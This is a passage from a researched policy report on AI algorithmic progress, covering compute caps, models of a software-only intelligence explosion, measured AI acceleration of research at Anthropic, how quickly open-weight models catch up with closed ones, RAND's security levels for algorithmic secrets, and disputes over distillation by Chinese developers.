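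A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also leave room for many gains that depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies that compare mixture-of-experts with ordinary transformers. One finds a sevenfold advantage for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the other finds a 20-fold advantage for runs of 10^20. Their estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the advantage grows with compute, and both measure it well below the proposed cap. Some other methods help small runs most. Another paper that Forethought cites finds that filtering the training data improves results when compute is scarce but harms them when there is enough of it. Methods like this weaken a cap directly, because they most help the developers who have to stay under it.

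Post-training is the most serious gap in the argument. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale in the way that Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining. Forethought thinks scale probably matters a lot, because a model must solve some problems by itself before training can reward it, and small models stop improving sooner. But a developer under a compute cap would not have to start with a small or weak model, because it could spend its whole allowance on improving an existing open-weight one. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 suggests that post-training can add a lot of capability with relatively little compute.

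Barnett's list covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show how much compute post-training research needs. In 2025 he thought that such research might need much less compute, because post-training itself did, but he warned that this could change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning.

The claim that growing compute defeats suppression is also less certain than the transformer example suggests. A method becomes obvious only to someone who tries it at a large enough scale. If a handful of companies had clusters that large, a government could supervise them much more easily than it could supervise every researcher with a few chips.

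### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI systems that can do research could supply a company with far more labour than it can hire. Whether they would overcome a shortage of compute depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. With more thought, researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers will only add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

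Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it rises slightly less than twofold, and adding more labour can't push it past that limit.

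In the full model, algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent φ describes whether ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI systems do the research, a higher A also increases L, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. This feedback might keep accelerating progress without new chips, a scenario called a software-only intelligence explosion.

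If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ > 1. They find φ > 1 fairly implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The companies responded by using so much more compute per employee that σ came out at 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

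A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. It counts experiments near the size of the company's frontier training runs instead of raw compute. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as the price of compute fell. This version estimated σ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

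The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, that assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first result is also fragile, because σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies complements, whereas the first result implied substitutes.

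Later theoretical work has not settled the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves shortages of experimental compute to future research.

AI researchers run on chips, so for any value of σ, a limit on a company's total compute would restrict both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they could run. A limit on the size of a single training run would not directly restrict either.

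### How far AI has sped up research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It does not measure how much faster the work went.

In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research, starting from the observation that Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and AI had not sped up anything else, a standard formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much output per researcher. Overall progress should speed up by less, because it also depends on compute.

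In November, METR published a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, compute and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

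The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when they include other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also say little about messier work. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses the finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.)

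Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up research, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the November study that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, calling it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

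Compute may still have been important despite the finding about training compute, because experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. After allowing for growth in research compute, he credits AI with less than half of Anthropic's acceleration and concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute.

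AI can also reduce the compute needed for each discovery. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run.

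The efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. AI researchers are therefore getting good results with much less compute, but the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

The tasks also used little compute. Each attempt had at most 40 hours of H100 time, or about 6 × 10^19 FLOP at the chip speed assumed for the sixteen-chip cluster. The transformer's inventors used somewhat less, 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a budget of this size can be enough for a major discovery. But the test cannot show whether AI is equally good at finding methods whose benefits appear only in much larger runs.

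Sherburn gave the models their research problems, whereas human researchers also have to decide what is worth studying. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by asking models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on research compute would slow progress in these conditions. If labour stayed the same, a tenfold cut would reduce progress to about 35 per cent of its previous rate. A company would need 6.6 times as much research labour to make up the loss, more than twice the increase that METR inferred in July. If AI researchers also used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the people they replaced, the same cut would reduce progress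 to about 52 per cent of its previous rate. The formula assumes that σ is 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If σ is in fact close to zero, a cut in research compute would slow progress much more, and extra AI researchers would do little to restore it.

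## How quickly does algorithmic knowledge spread?

Limits on compute may slow the discovery of new methods, but they do much less to stop developers from copying methods that already work. A company that keeps a method secret, or a government that denies its rivals chips, gains a long head start if copying takes years but only a short one if it takes weeks.

The spread of a method involves four separate delays:

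- the time until other developers know about the idea;
- the time until one of them has a working version;
- the time until a rival's model performs as well as the original;
- the time until a model that good runs on cheap hardware.

Companies learn about ideas and implement them in private, so outsiders rarely know when either happens. Outsiders can see when models are released and how they score, so almost every published figure measures how long rivals take to match a capability. This is only indirect evidence of how quickly ideas spread.

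Epoch AI points out that a company able to copy a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. A lag of three or four months is therefore compatible with ideas spreading almost at once. The lag can also be shorter than the time an idea takes to spread, because a company can match a rival's scores without knowing its methods, by using more compute, better data or distillation. Lags are also normally measured from the release of the leader's model, although the leader may have had the method for months by then.

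### What slowed the spread of GPT-3

The most detailed history is of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. Ben Cottier studied it and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in late 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, a delay Cottier counts as 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed.

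Missing ideas caused little of that delay, because most of the necessary insights became public. Cottier found that the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train very large models. He estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90 per cent interval 3 to 81). OpenAI probably used about $49 million of compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta used about $6 million two years later. Newer chips account for much of the saving, and published methods and free software also made training easier.

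Money could partly replace skill. Cottier thought a team with about $10 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 with four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. If the team had only $2 million, it would have needed staff and hardware that just three to seven laboratories in the world had. Most of these figures are his best guesses, but compute costs so much more than anything else that the ranking is probably right.

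Ideas mattered more to the companies that were already rich. DeepMind and Google had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier concludes that they did not realise how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with scale. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken six months (90 per cent interval: one to 18 months) to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them.

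OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. Cottier thinks both delays slowed the spread significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. Because of the Gopher delay, anyone relying on publication dates would have thought DeepMind was much further behind OpenAI than it was.

### Knowing that something is possible

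A developer can help its rivals without publishing anything about its methods, because once it shows that something works, they know it is worth pursuing. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke four minutes after Roger Bannister first did so in 1954. Cottier's case studies fit this pattern, since publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up its spread than donated compute or free software did.

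DeepMind's protein program, AlphaFold 2, is a clearer test, because the company at first disclosed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that outline to build a similar but less accurate program, RoseTTAFold, without knowing the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

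Knowledge of how to train reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. OpenAI released the final version of o1 on 5 December, so if R1 matched that version, DeepSeek was 46 days behind.

Other companies may have got reasoning training working long before they released models that used it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced it within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic copied the idea more than ten times faster than its release date suggests.

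R1 may not have matched o1. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, with several chances to improve their answers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), by the benchmark's makers, argues that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up with OpenAI's on these problems. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 still fell short, as did the best models from three other Chinese developers. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched it on WeirdML.

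By October 2025, however, Epoch AI scored the improved R1 at 139.6 and o1 at 140.6 on its capabilities index, a broad average of benchmarks. The difference is well within the margin of error. DeepSeek had apparently matched o1 on familiar tests sooner than on unusual ones. WeirdML calls its conclusions tentative because there were very few models to compare.

### How far behind are open-weight models now?

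Most recent estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

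In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because four months is within the earlier interval and the method had changed. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

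The choice of benchmarks makes an even larger difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
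|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: public science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025: public mathematics problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench: CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges chosen by CAISI | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |

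DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on public questions in science and mathematics, but much worse on the two tests that CAISI kept from developers. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, deliberately or by accident. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But CAISI's figure still depends on which tests it included and how it weighted them. DeepSeek was clearly behind Opus 4.6 on only three of nine tests, and CAISI gave each of five fields equal weight, so three mathematics tests on which DeepSeek did well counted as one field.

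*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team behind WeirdML, found the same pattern in a wider comparison using results from 17 benchmarks. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Some of the private results probably exaggerate the gap. OpenAI paid for one of the benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its models' scores. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. However, the team speculates that open-weight models are even further behind in real work than on private tests, because large companies with closed models get more feedback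 from business customers.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. In its data, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would shrink if both trends continued. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

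*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, using a different index. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An average over time will therefore be longer than the lag on the day of a release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

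Raschka's figures give the age of the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. They cannot predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model on 3 December. If that takes unusually long, nobody will be able to measure the delay until it ends.

### The lag in hacking ability

General averages are a poor guide to how quickly a particular dangerous capability spreads. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking skills in October 2026 to compare open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

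AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had reached a similar result in July with an earlier version, GLM-5.2. On short hacking tasks, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that take many steps to break into, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

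Kimi K3.1 Pro looks closer to the frontier on Raschka's general index than on hacking tests. In December, AISI found that Kimi did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen. Even a model several months behind can be dangerous. In an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

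### Unreleased models and closed rivals

All of these comparisons, including CAISI's, start from public releases. If a leading company does not release its best model, the true gap between its methods and those in open-weight models is larger than any of these estimates. Epoch AI gives this as one of two reasons its estimate may be too short, along with open-weight models' weaker results on private benchmarks. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

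Companies behind the frontier have unreleased models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The November date is the right one for someone who worries about what anyone can download, but it overstates how long Moonshot took to catch up.

Four leading companies reached about the same level on Epoch AI's index within roughly two months in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) both came out on 5 February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) followed two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark (155.1) came out on 8 April. Open-weight models were still 8 points behind on average, so their lag is a poor guide to the delay between leading companies. The four companies may have used different methods, but if any of them had an important secret, it did not produce a visible lead.

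### When a capability reaches cheap hardware

Once a developer has published a model's weights, running it can be cheap. Cottier estimated in 2022 that running BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million words.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Its later index scores fit that finding. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion weights. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 18 gigabytes, which a high-end consumer card can hold. The model scored 144.9 on the index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model of August 2025.

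Small models do not match their teachers in everything, however. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models by distillation. The one with 32 billion weights scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 80 per cent for R1, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 per cent. Small models also tend to recall fewer facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of abilities.

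Someone who had to train a comparable model independently would wait much longer than a year. In the earlier example, with sixteen H100s and the compute needed falling threefold each year, the wait would be 5.7 years.

### How much time a secret or a control could buy

How much time a lab gains by keeping a method secret depends on what else its rivals lack. Suppose a rival needs four months to work out the method after seeing that it works, six months to acquire chips and engineers, and three months to train a model. It can study the method while it builds its cluster, so it catches up after nine months, just as it would have if the lab had published everything. A rival that already has the chips and engineers would take seven months if the method were secret and three if it were published, so the lab gains four months.

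Hiding the result as well as the method delays rivals longer, because they do not know that they should start. If rivals took six months to discover that the capability was possible, the one without chips would catch up after 15 months and the well-equipped one after 13. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was also six months, though his interval was wide. But selling access to a model reveals what it can do, so a company can keep this kind of secret only by giving up that revenue.

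Controls on compute can stay effective for longer than secrecy. GPT-3's methods were largely public, but replicating it still took 23 months, mainly because of the cost of compute. That delay is a poor guide to today, since many more engineers now know how to train large models and any of them can start from published weights. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Leaders can also copy followers, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if ideas from elsewhere were enough. Distillation helps followers more, but Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

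The open-weight lag also depends on a few companies' decisions to publish. By Raschka's figures, if Chinese companies had kept their weights private, the public would have been 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December instead of 93. Those decisions can change quickly. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Baidu began publishing weights after R1 came out.

A lag of about four months gives the leaders a lasting advantage over anyone who relies on open weights, because each new model renews the lead. But if a capability is dangerous at a fixed level, the lag delays its spread only once. On current estimates, governments would have two to ten months between the first public release of a model with that capability and the point when anyone could download an equivalent, and developers cannot recall published weights.

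## Can developers keep algorithmic insights secret?

Keeping a method secret may give a developer a lead of several months over rivals who already have chips and engineers. Good security can prevent many thefts, but it cannot stop a rival from reading a paper, hiring a researcher or studying a product, all of which are usually legal.

### Why an insight is harder to protect than a model

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, compared model weights with algorithmic secrets. The weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, so a thief would have some difficulty moving them. An algorithmic secret can often be written in a few sentences, and sometimes in one.

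A company can keep its weights on guarded servers and ban copies on laptops, but it cannot restrict a method this way because researchers have to discuss the method, write it down and turn it into code before the company benefits from it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND study is the most detailed work on this problem, name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, the number of employees who need it, the places where it exists, and how easily outsiders can detect it. For example, the idea of a reasoning model is obvious to anyone who uses one, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's importance and how easy it is to defend.

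Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone who can train models, but that person can apply it to every model they build afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. A developer who had obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have improved each later generation of its own models.

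Toner cites two known thefts from leading companies. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company develops its technology. The public learned of this only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage, although much of what he took concerned Google's chips. There may have been other thefts, since companies have little reason to publicise them and may never notice some of them.

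### What protection would take

RAND adapted its framework from an earlier one for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They also searched the literature on AI security and past thefts. The experts judged which attack routes were feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where the proposed protection was too weak or stricter than necessary.

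The resulting list has 44 routes in nine classes, which range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of employees. Thirty-eight also apply to weights. The other six matter mainly because people can describe an insight to each other or see it on a screen.

The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. Several of the routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so even amateurs could use them.

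RAND then defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Attacker | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Uses basic protections such as two-step login, encrypted disks and monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Applies standard good practice everywhere, trains staff, and shares sensitive research only with teams that need it |
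| 3 | A criminal group with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Labels and tracks documents, screens new staff, watches for unusual behaviour, and bans personal devices from research |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Isolates networks, shields rooms, reviews what staff publish, and restricts their travel and remote work |
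| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Admits only vetted staff, confines the work to isolated and hardened sites, and may house people there |

The central measure is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each employee sees only part of it. A company that cannot keep an insight in one place can still limit how many people and devices hold it and how much a single leak reveals. At level 2, this is an informal habit. At level 3, software enforces formal lists of who may see what. At level 4, encryption also separates the compartments, so a spy hired into one cannot reach the others. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

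Dividing insights into compartments limits what one researcher can leak, but it also makes useful combinations harder to find. Suppose a company has 20 important insights that all its researchers can see, and then splits them evenly among five compartments, with each researcher given access to only one. A disloyal researcher can now reveal four insights instead of 20. But there are 190 ways to pair 20 insights, and only 30 of those pairs fall within a single compartment. No researcher knows both insights in any of the other 160 pairs, so none can notice that the two work well together.

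AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so strict compartments would hurt their work more than many other kinds of secret project would be hurt. Levels 4 and 5 would also require laboratory staff to report certain relationships, and level 5 would bar them from working on protected insights from home.

Companies probably could not reach these levels alone. Government-standard vetting and accredited secure buildings can take years to arrange, and some measures may be impossible without government help. Toner adds that state employment law may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff as closely as serious protection requires. She also warns against broad measures that would drive away foreign researchers, on whom American AI companies depend heavily.

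Levels 1 and 2 are much easier to reach, and RAND thinks many leading developers may already meet them. Level 3 is comparable to what security-conscious defence contractors do.

The framework is based on expert judgement, not on tests of real companies, and only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise. The panel was therefore better placed to judge attacks than how much the defences would slow research. Its members also disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as rooms that block radio signals. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The study does not estimate how long a secret would last at each level.

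### How ideas leave a company lawfully

American trade-secret law punishes theft, but it allows rivals to discover a method independently or work it out from a product they have bought. Toner says researchers also often carry algorithmic secrets between companies and countries when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

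A researcher who changes jobs must still keep the old employer's trade secrets, but those are hard to separate from general skill. For example, a researcher who knows which approaches failed can steer a new team away from an expensive dead end without copying a file or describing a secret method.

A released model's speed, outputs and test results also offer clues to its design. Open-weight models reveal far more, because anyone who runs one needs to know its architecture. But the weights do not show what data the developer used or how it trained the model.

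### What laboratories still publish

Publication is the simplest lawful way for algorithmic insights to spread, and the leading Western laboratories have restricted what they publish. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size and training data. When the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the size, the architecture and the training method.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before release, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer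 papers "for general use now".

A paper held back for six months may appear after others have caught up, because open-weight models lag closed ones by less than six months on average.

DeepMind still publishes a great deal. *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026), an essay on why companies share their work, counts more than 175 DeepMind papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A company can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the few that would help a competitor most, so this total is consistent with the *Financial Times* reporting. Outsiders cannot count withheld papers, so the evidence comes mainly from what staff tell reporters and what companies leave out when they release a new model.

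*Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski was urging academics to stay out of the big technology companies and publish openly, because frontier companies were publishing less.

Chinese developers disclose more about their best models. DeepSeek published the engineering behind V3, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 as an open model in spring 2026 (O'Reilly, *Radar Trends to Watch*, 2026). Alibaba is an exception because it keeps its top models closed.

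This makes the exchange of ideas lopsided. American companies can read how DeepSeek trained V3, but DeepSeek cannot read how OpenAI trained GPT-5. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American companies that have also built products on Chinese open models.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers, lets a developer benefit from a rival's methods without learning what they are. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Distilling a competitor's model is contentious, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it.

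The student model can learn skills visible in the teacher's answers, such as writing code or working through a mathematics problem. It does not receive the teacher's weights, and its developer does not learn the architecture or the training recipe. Toner told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The student's developer still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it.

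AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved Alibaba's existing model Qwen2.5-72B through distillation, training it on answers from OpenAI's o1. In November 2024, they selected about 5,000 answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

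Companies have been accused of extracting data from competitors' models on a much larger scale. Just Security traces the accusations back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

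If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, or about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But a small amount of data can have a large effect late in training, as the gains from reasoning training show, so the volume does not measure how much the companies benefited.

The US government thinks Chinese AI companies have benefited enormously from distilling American models. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing so on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say that the Chinese government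 probably knew about it.

Some of the dates do not fit. The agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released it a month after R1. They date this activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these models for later updates, but it could not have used them to train the original R1.

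China rejected the accusation the next day. The foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

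Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. According to a US official cited by Reuters, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no firm commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Toner, who had seen strong evidence of distillation by April, still thought it unlikely to be the main factor. V3's design supports her view, because DeepSeek cut training costs with methods such as low-precision arithmetic, which it could not have learned from another model's answers.

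Developers can make distillation harder but probably cannot prevent it while they sell access to their models. The three agencies advise developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Toner points out that strict filters also block honest customers, and that company lawyers recommend limiting cooperation between competitors for fear of breaking antitrust law.

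Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April, when the White House issued an earlier accusation, that better detection might still leave companies that depend on distillation in a weak position (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

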